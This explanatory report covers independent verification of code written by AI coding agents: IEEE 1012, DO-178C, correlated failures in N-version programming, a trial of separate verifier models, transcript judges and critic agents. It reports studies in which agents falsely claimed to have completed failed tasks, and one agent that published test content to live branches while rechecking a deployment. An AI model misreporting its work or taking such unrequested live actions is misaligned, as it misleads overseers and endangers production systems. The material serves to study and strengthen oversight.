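A team that uses CI already has most of an execution record in its logs. It mainly needs to add the list of expected tests and restrict who can submit a result. Before enforcing the new gate, the team can run it for a few weeks without blocking any changes and count how many sound ones it would have refused.

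## Verification by someone or something other than the builder

Even a genuine execution record can't reveal a misreading that the code and its tests share, or a case the agent never thought to test. To catch these problems, a team needs the second remedy, which is to have an independent verifier judge the work.

### Three kinds of independence

The engineering association IEEE had a standard for verification, IEEE 1012, long before agents wrote code. It distinguishes three kinds of independence. Technical independence means the verifiers form their own understanding of the problem. Managerial independence means they, not the head of development, decide what to examine and how. Financial independence means the development team doesn't control their budget. The current edition (IEEE, 2025) varies its requirements with a system's integrity level, which broadly reflects how much harm a failure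 could do.

The US National Academies recommend more verification when changes are large and deadlines are critical, but warn that deadlines and tight budgets can push managers to do less.

Sion and April adapt the three kinds to coding agents and replace financial independence with independence of incentives:

| Kind | Among people | With a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | The verifier works from the requirements, not from the developer's explanation | The verifier never sees the builder's conversation, reasoning or tests, and may be a different model |
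| Managerial | Someone outside the development team directs the verifier | The builder's own process can't start, configure or stop the verifier |
| Financial, or incentive | The verifier has a separate budget | Nothing rewards the verifier for a pass |

Coding agents commonly launch a second agent to review their work, but this review is only partly independent. The reviewer starts with a fresh context, but the builder chooses what to show it and whether to act on its findings.

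Full independence is expensive, so aviation demands it in proportion to the danger. DO-178C, the document that aviation authorities use to approve airborne software, assigns each piece of software a level according to the worst effect of its failure. It then sets objectives for that level. For some of them, the person who verifies an item may not be the person who wrote it. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* gives these numbers:

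| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

Other published counts of the last column are three lower at each level from A to D, but rise in the same way. Level A has only two more objectives than level B, yet twelve more of its objectives need independence, so the two levels differ mainly in who does the checking. A shop could apply the same idea by requiring an independent check of the refund rule but not of a button's color.

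### Separately written programs can fail together

People who work separately can still make the same mistakes. The classic evidence is a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. It tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently, which some safety-critical systems rely on when they run several versions and accept the majority's answer.

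Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two universities to write the same program without discussing it. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

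The programs were good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. From each program's failure rate *p*, Knight and Leveson calculated how often two or more would fail on the same test if their failures were unrelated:

```text
P(none fails)        = (1 − p1) × (1 − p2) × ... × (1 − p27)
P(exactly one fails) = P(none fails) × [p1/(1 − p1) + ... + p27/(1 − p27)]
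P(two or more fail)  = 1 − P(none fails) − P(exactly one fails)
```

Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Knight and Leveson report that this is 100.51 standard deviations above the expected number, which implies that about 126 were expected. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

A verifier may fail on the same cases as the builder, as two programs from different universities did. Version 8, from the University of Virginia, failed 323 tests, and version 20, from the University of California at Irvine, failed all of them too. Less than one shared failure would be expected by chance.

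About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, or that ordinary testing removes individual slips and leaves the shared misconceptions. They studied one small program, and they conclude only that the gain from multiple versions may be smaller than the theory predicts.

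In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI. They combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200-test screen. Two or more of those 48 failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

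Combining programs still helped. A single program failed 387 times on average, while a group of three that voted failed 131 times, and 68% of the possible groups never failed.

Using different models gives some protection, according to *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026). The study tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Letting five programs vote raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs failed independently. When one model wrote all the programs, voting achieved less than 30% of the expected gain.

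These experiments measured programs rather than verifiers. But a verifier that writes tests also has to work out the right answer from the specification, so it may well make mistakes in the same places as the builder.

### A trial of separate verifiers

Sion and April compared a builder's own tests with tests from separate verifiers, and registered their two main hypotheses in advance. The builder, Claude Sonnet 5.5, worked on three small services, each with a specification of ten requirements. Sion and April wrote the specification for the documents and payments service. Two other models, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Qwen 3.7-Plus, wrote the specifications for room bookings and equipment loans.

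Each service came with a correct reference program and a set of planted faults, 46 in all. A fault was one small edit that the visible tests missed and the hidden tests caught. Sonnet built every service five times and wrote tests for it each time. A verifier in a fresh context, without Sonnet's conversation or tests, then wrote its own. The researchers counted how many of the planted faults each set of tests detected:

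| Tests written by | Documents and payments | Room bookings | Equipment loans | All faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The builder | 77.1% | 84.7% | 93.3% | 85.1% |
| The same model in a fresh context | 92.9% | 100% | 93.3% | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.5 in a fresh context | 72.9% | 91.8% | 90.7% | 85.1% |

Sion and April used a sign test to check whether the same-model verifier's lead could be luck. For each fault, they compared how often the verifier's and the builder's tests had detected it over the five runs. The verifier's tests did better on 11 faults, the builder's did better on one, and the other 34 were ties. If both sets of tests were equally good, each of the 12 untied faults would be like a coin toss. A split at least as uneven as 11 to 1 occurs in 26 of the 4,096 possible sequences of 12 tosses, so p = 0.006.

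That is good evidence that the fresh context helped on these services, but it rests on only 12 faults. Seven of them came from room bookings, and the two sets of tests did equally well on equipment loans. The faults commonly involved a subtle rule that the builder had implemented correctly but never tested.

Sion and April think that a strong builder and precise specifications may explain why Sonnet's own programs passed every hidden test. After a pilot, they had rewritten one specification to spell out four subtle interactions. The trial therefore tested only one of the three reasons that self-written tests fall short, which is that they omit cases. It could not measure whether a separate verifier catches a misreading, which Knight and Leveson's result gives reason to doubt.

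### The specification first, then the code

The verifiers worked in two phases. In Phase A, a verifier saw the specification and the name of the component, but neither the code nor the builder's tests. At the refund shop, it would read the rule and write a test checking that an unapproved refund of 501 dollars gives "held", whatever limit the builder had used. The system then froze these tests so that the code could not influence them.

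In Phase B, the verifier could read the code but not change it. It also received up to six mutants that its tests had missed and could add tests to catch them.

When a test failed, the builder received the input, the observed behavior and the requirement its program had violated, but not the test itself, because revealing it would make the hidden tests a new target. The verifier never repaired the code, because Sion and April expect that a verifier would take on a builder's incentives if it made repairs.

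Phase A alone detected 90.6% of the faults, Phase B alone 93.7%, and the two together 95.4%. In the combined version, counting each fault once per run, 27 cases were caught only by Phase A tests and 7 only by Phase B tests. Sion and April conclude that Phase A contributes most of the fault detection. The order of the phases probably explains part of that difference, since Phase B started with the Phase A tests and there was little reason to repeat them.

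Phase B alone may also look better here than it would elsewhere, because all the code the verifiers read was correct and couldn't mislead them. Konstantinou and colleagues found that models detected far fewer faults when they could see the faulty code. Freezing the specification-based tests before the verifiers read the code protects against this.

Phase A also exposed ambiguities that a person could settle before release. Sion and April had deliberately left five points open in one specification. In at least three of five runs, the same-model verifier asked about two of them: whether a rule to ignore capitalization covered letters outside the basic English alphabet, and whether an empty idempotency key was valid. The builder, GPT-5.5 and a verifier that began with the code never raised either question.

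### Correct programs that the gate blocked

Sion and April also simulated a gate that released a program only if it passed every one of the verifier's tests. With the same-model verifier, the gate blocked 14 of the 15 programs, although all 15 were correct.

Some of these blocks came from a mistake in the researchers' test harness, the software that ran the tests. Pytest lets a developer write one test and run it with several inputs, which it passes to the test as arguments. The harness called every test without arguments, so tests written this way stopped with an error before they checked anything. They were 282 of the 323 tests that had looked invalid. The gate treated them as failures even though their results were unknown.

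In one run, the builder recognized that the errors arose because the harness had called the tests without their arguments. It said so in its reply and left its correct code unchanged.

The gate still blocked 8 of the 15 programs after the researchers ran these tests properly. Only 0.7% of the same-model verifier's tests were false oracles, but one is enough to block a release. Most false oracles in the trial asserted something that the specification left open, such as whether to accept passwords made of characters that a computer can't encode. GPT-5.5's tests had a lower detection rate but also raised fewer false alarms, blocking 4 programs before the correction and none afterwards.

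A person could settle many of these cases quickly if the gate showed the disputed test and the builder's objection. If it showed only "block", the developer would look for a fault that isn't there. The trial also doesn't show how many bad releases such a gate would stop, because it included none.

The same-model verifier used about 126,000 tokens per program, in addition to what the builder used. That is a modest amount for a payment service, but a team would also have to count the time people spend on false alarms.

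### Does the verifier need to be a different model?

*SDAD* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) proposes a way to develop software with agents from detailed specifications. It advises teams not to let the model family that wrote or repaired the tests approve a release, unless they have built in redundancy such as independent agents, fixed checks by a program or human sign-off. Nguyen and Nguyen based this advice on their reading of earlier work and did not test it in an experiment.

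The trial does not necessarily contradict them, even though GPT-5.5 detected fewer faults than a second copy of the builder's own model. The same-model verifier did better on thirteen faults and GPT-5.5 did better on none (p = 0.0005). But Sion and April tried only one pair of models, and GPT-5.5 may have been worse at writing tests for these services, which would hide any advantage from its different training.

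One pair of models can show that changing the provider doesn't guarantee better verification. To separate the effects of skill and diversity, researchers would need each model to both build and verify, on tasks hard enough for the builders to make mistakes. Skill would be the likely explanation if Sonnet's tests caught more faults in both models' programs, and diversity would be more likely if each model's tests caught more faults in the other's programs than in its own.

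The strongest argument for verifying with a different model is that it might not share the builder's misreading, but the builder in this trial didn't misread anything. Nogueira and colleagues' results suggest that mixing models helps somewhat when programs are wrong. Using a different model is therefore a reasonable precaution, provided that it is also a capable tester. Nguyen and Nguyen's exception would cover a verifier from the same model family as the builder if a human signs off.

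### AI judges that read transcripts

An easier way to verify an agent's work is to give another model the transcript and ask whether the task succeeded. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested this on 9,876 recorded runs of simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company, with agents from eight model families. A program had compared the final state of the database with the correct one, so Advani knew which runs had failed. Advani calls a run a "false success" if the agent claimed to have completed a task that had failed, for example by announcing a refund that was not in the database.

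Five models acted as judges, each with five different prompts, and Advani scored them by AUROC. This is the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real success, with ties counting as half. A perfect judge gets 1, and one that guesses gets 0.5.

The best result among the judges was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when Advani removed the agent's closing message. It scored 0.58 with the message included and 0.63 when given the full task specification as well as the transcript.

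The judges seem to have relied on confident language. Three of them rated runs with phrases such as "successfully" as more complete than runs in which the agent admitted a problem, regardless of the real outcome. A simple program that Advani trained on the wording of past runs did better, with an AUROC of 0.83 on new tasks. If a team reviewed the 10% of runs that each method ranked as most suspicious, it would find 72% of the false successes with this program and 13% with the best judge. Half of the program's alarms would be false. Its AUROC also fell to about 0.7 when Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on shop runs, or the reverse.

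These results may not hold for current judges, since the five tested included GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. Yang and colleagues' detector, which uses GPT-6 Astra, found 87% of unsupported claims in coding logs. Its task was also easier, because it checked whether the log supported each claim, while Advani's judges had to decide whether the whole task had succeeded.

In the airline and shop tasks, agents falsely claimed success in 45% to 48% of their failures. In the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check the state of the system, they did so in 3%. This fits the idea that agents make fewer false claims when a second party can check the system, which Advani treats as a hypothesis. Only one setting allowed such checks, it produced just 15 false claims of success, and its tasks differed in other ways.

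Advani found the same problem in a second dataset, AppWorld, where agents write code to operate personal apps. Agents claimed success in 75.8% of the failed runs in which they reported an outcome. These agents used GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeekCoder, which are several generations old, so the figure is a poor guide to current agents.

### A critic that runs its own checks

A judge that reads only a transcript depends on what the builder chose to do and write. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave the second model access to the work itself. The study compared 17 ways of organizing checks, using seven coding models on selected tasks from Terminal-Bench, which consists of command-line jobs, and SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real bugs in open-source projects.

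In some designs, the agent had to recheck its own work when it tried to finish. In others, a separate model called a critic started with a fresh context and ran its own checks in the same workspace. The critic couldn't change the files, but it sent its findings to the agent, which then revised the work.

| Design | Gain on Terminal-Bench | Gain on SWE-bench | Cost relative to no added check |
|---|---|---|---|
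| Agent told to keep working when it tries to finish | 2.1 to 6.0 points | 4.1 to 6.2 points | 1.48 to 1.76 times |
| Separate critic | 5.9 to 9.5 points | 3.9 to 6.6 points | 1.00 to 1.25 times |

The gains are in the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over the seven models. The critic's advantage is clear on Terminal-Bench, but on SWE-bench the best self-check did about as well, though it cost about 50% more than no added check.

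One task asked for a search pattern that finds dates in log lines containing an IP address. The agent tested its pattern and declared the task complete, but the pattern failed when the critic tried a line with the date before the address. In another task, the agent had to translate a COBOL program into Python. The translation passed the agent's own checks, but when the critic tried a subtraction that went below zero, Python wrote a minus sign that the COBOL record format has no room for. The agent fixed both faults after seeing the critic's failing examples.

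Self-checking sometimes did harm. One agent that was told to recheck a deployment published test content to the live branches and left it there. It failed the task, which the same model had passed without the extra check.

The critic was always Qwen3.7-Plus, which costs less per token than six of the seven coding models. Two of the seven were also Qwen models. Averaged over the four critic designs, these two gained more than any of the others on Terminal-Bench and less than average on SWE-bench. The results don't show a consistent penalty for using a critic from the same family as the coding model, though the tasks were few and the models started from different levels.

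Additional reviews brought smaller gains. With one critic design on Terminal-Bench, 62.7% of tasks were solved after a single review and 66.1% after four successive reviews, so about a third still failed. A team can use a critic to improve the work, but a lack of objections from the critic is not evidence that the work is correct.

### What people should check

In *Your job is to deliver code you have proven to work*, the developer Simon Willison (2025) argues that whoever submits a change must show that it works, even if an agent wrote all of it. Willison asks them to try the change by hand and include an automated test that fails if someone removes the change. The evidence belongs in the pull request, for instance as commands with their output or a screen recording. Willison leaves this to a person because "a computer can never be held accountable." Nguyen and Nguyen likewise want an accountable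 person to approve each release after the automated checks.

At the refund shop, a manual test would mean logging in as a clerk and entering a 600-dollar refund without approval. This takes a minute and tests the whole path from the web page to the payment. It would expose a limit wrongly set at 5,000 dollars, or a page that marks every refund as approved, even if the agent's tests pass. It wouldn't reveal a mistake in handling refunds of exactly 500 dollars.

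The developer accountable for a rule is not necessarily an independent check on it. If they caused the misreading when they wrote the request, perhaps by typing 5,000, they would see nothing wrong in the result. When a rule controls money, someone else should confirm the number.

An obvious objection is that people can't keep up. If a team merges 400 changes a week and each needs 15 minutes of review, that is 100 hours a week. Sion and April accept that line-by-line review can't match the volume of code that agents produce. They would have people review the evidence instead, starting with a "Verification Contract" that a person approves before the agent writes any code. For the refund rule it might look like this:

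```text
Rule       Refunds above $500 need a manager's approval
Claims     An unapproved refund above $500 is held
           A refund of $500 or less is paid without approval
Evidence   Tests at $500, $501 and $10,000, entered through the web page
           Every mutant of the approval check killed
Open       Do two $300 refunds on the same order count as $600?
```

The shop's manager can check this without reading code, and would probably notice a wrong limit at once. The contract grows with the number of rules and risks, not with the length of the program. During the work, a person looks at the violations the verifier has found. At release, the person gets a report that lists each requirement as verified, partially verified, violated or not verified, and decides whether to release the program.

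Nobody has yet shown that this leads to better decisions. In the trial, the verifiers worked directly from the specifications, and Sion and April produced neither contracts nor reports. They call for a study of whether such a report helps people judge a release. People may also approve contracts without reading them, as many teams already merge agents' pull requests without review.

A contract can also leave out a rule, and then neither the builder nor the verifier has a reason to test it. Sion and April's example is whether an administrator may read every user's documents, a question that no builder or verifier in their trial raised.
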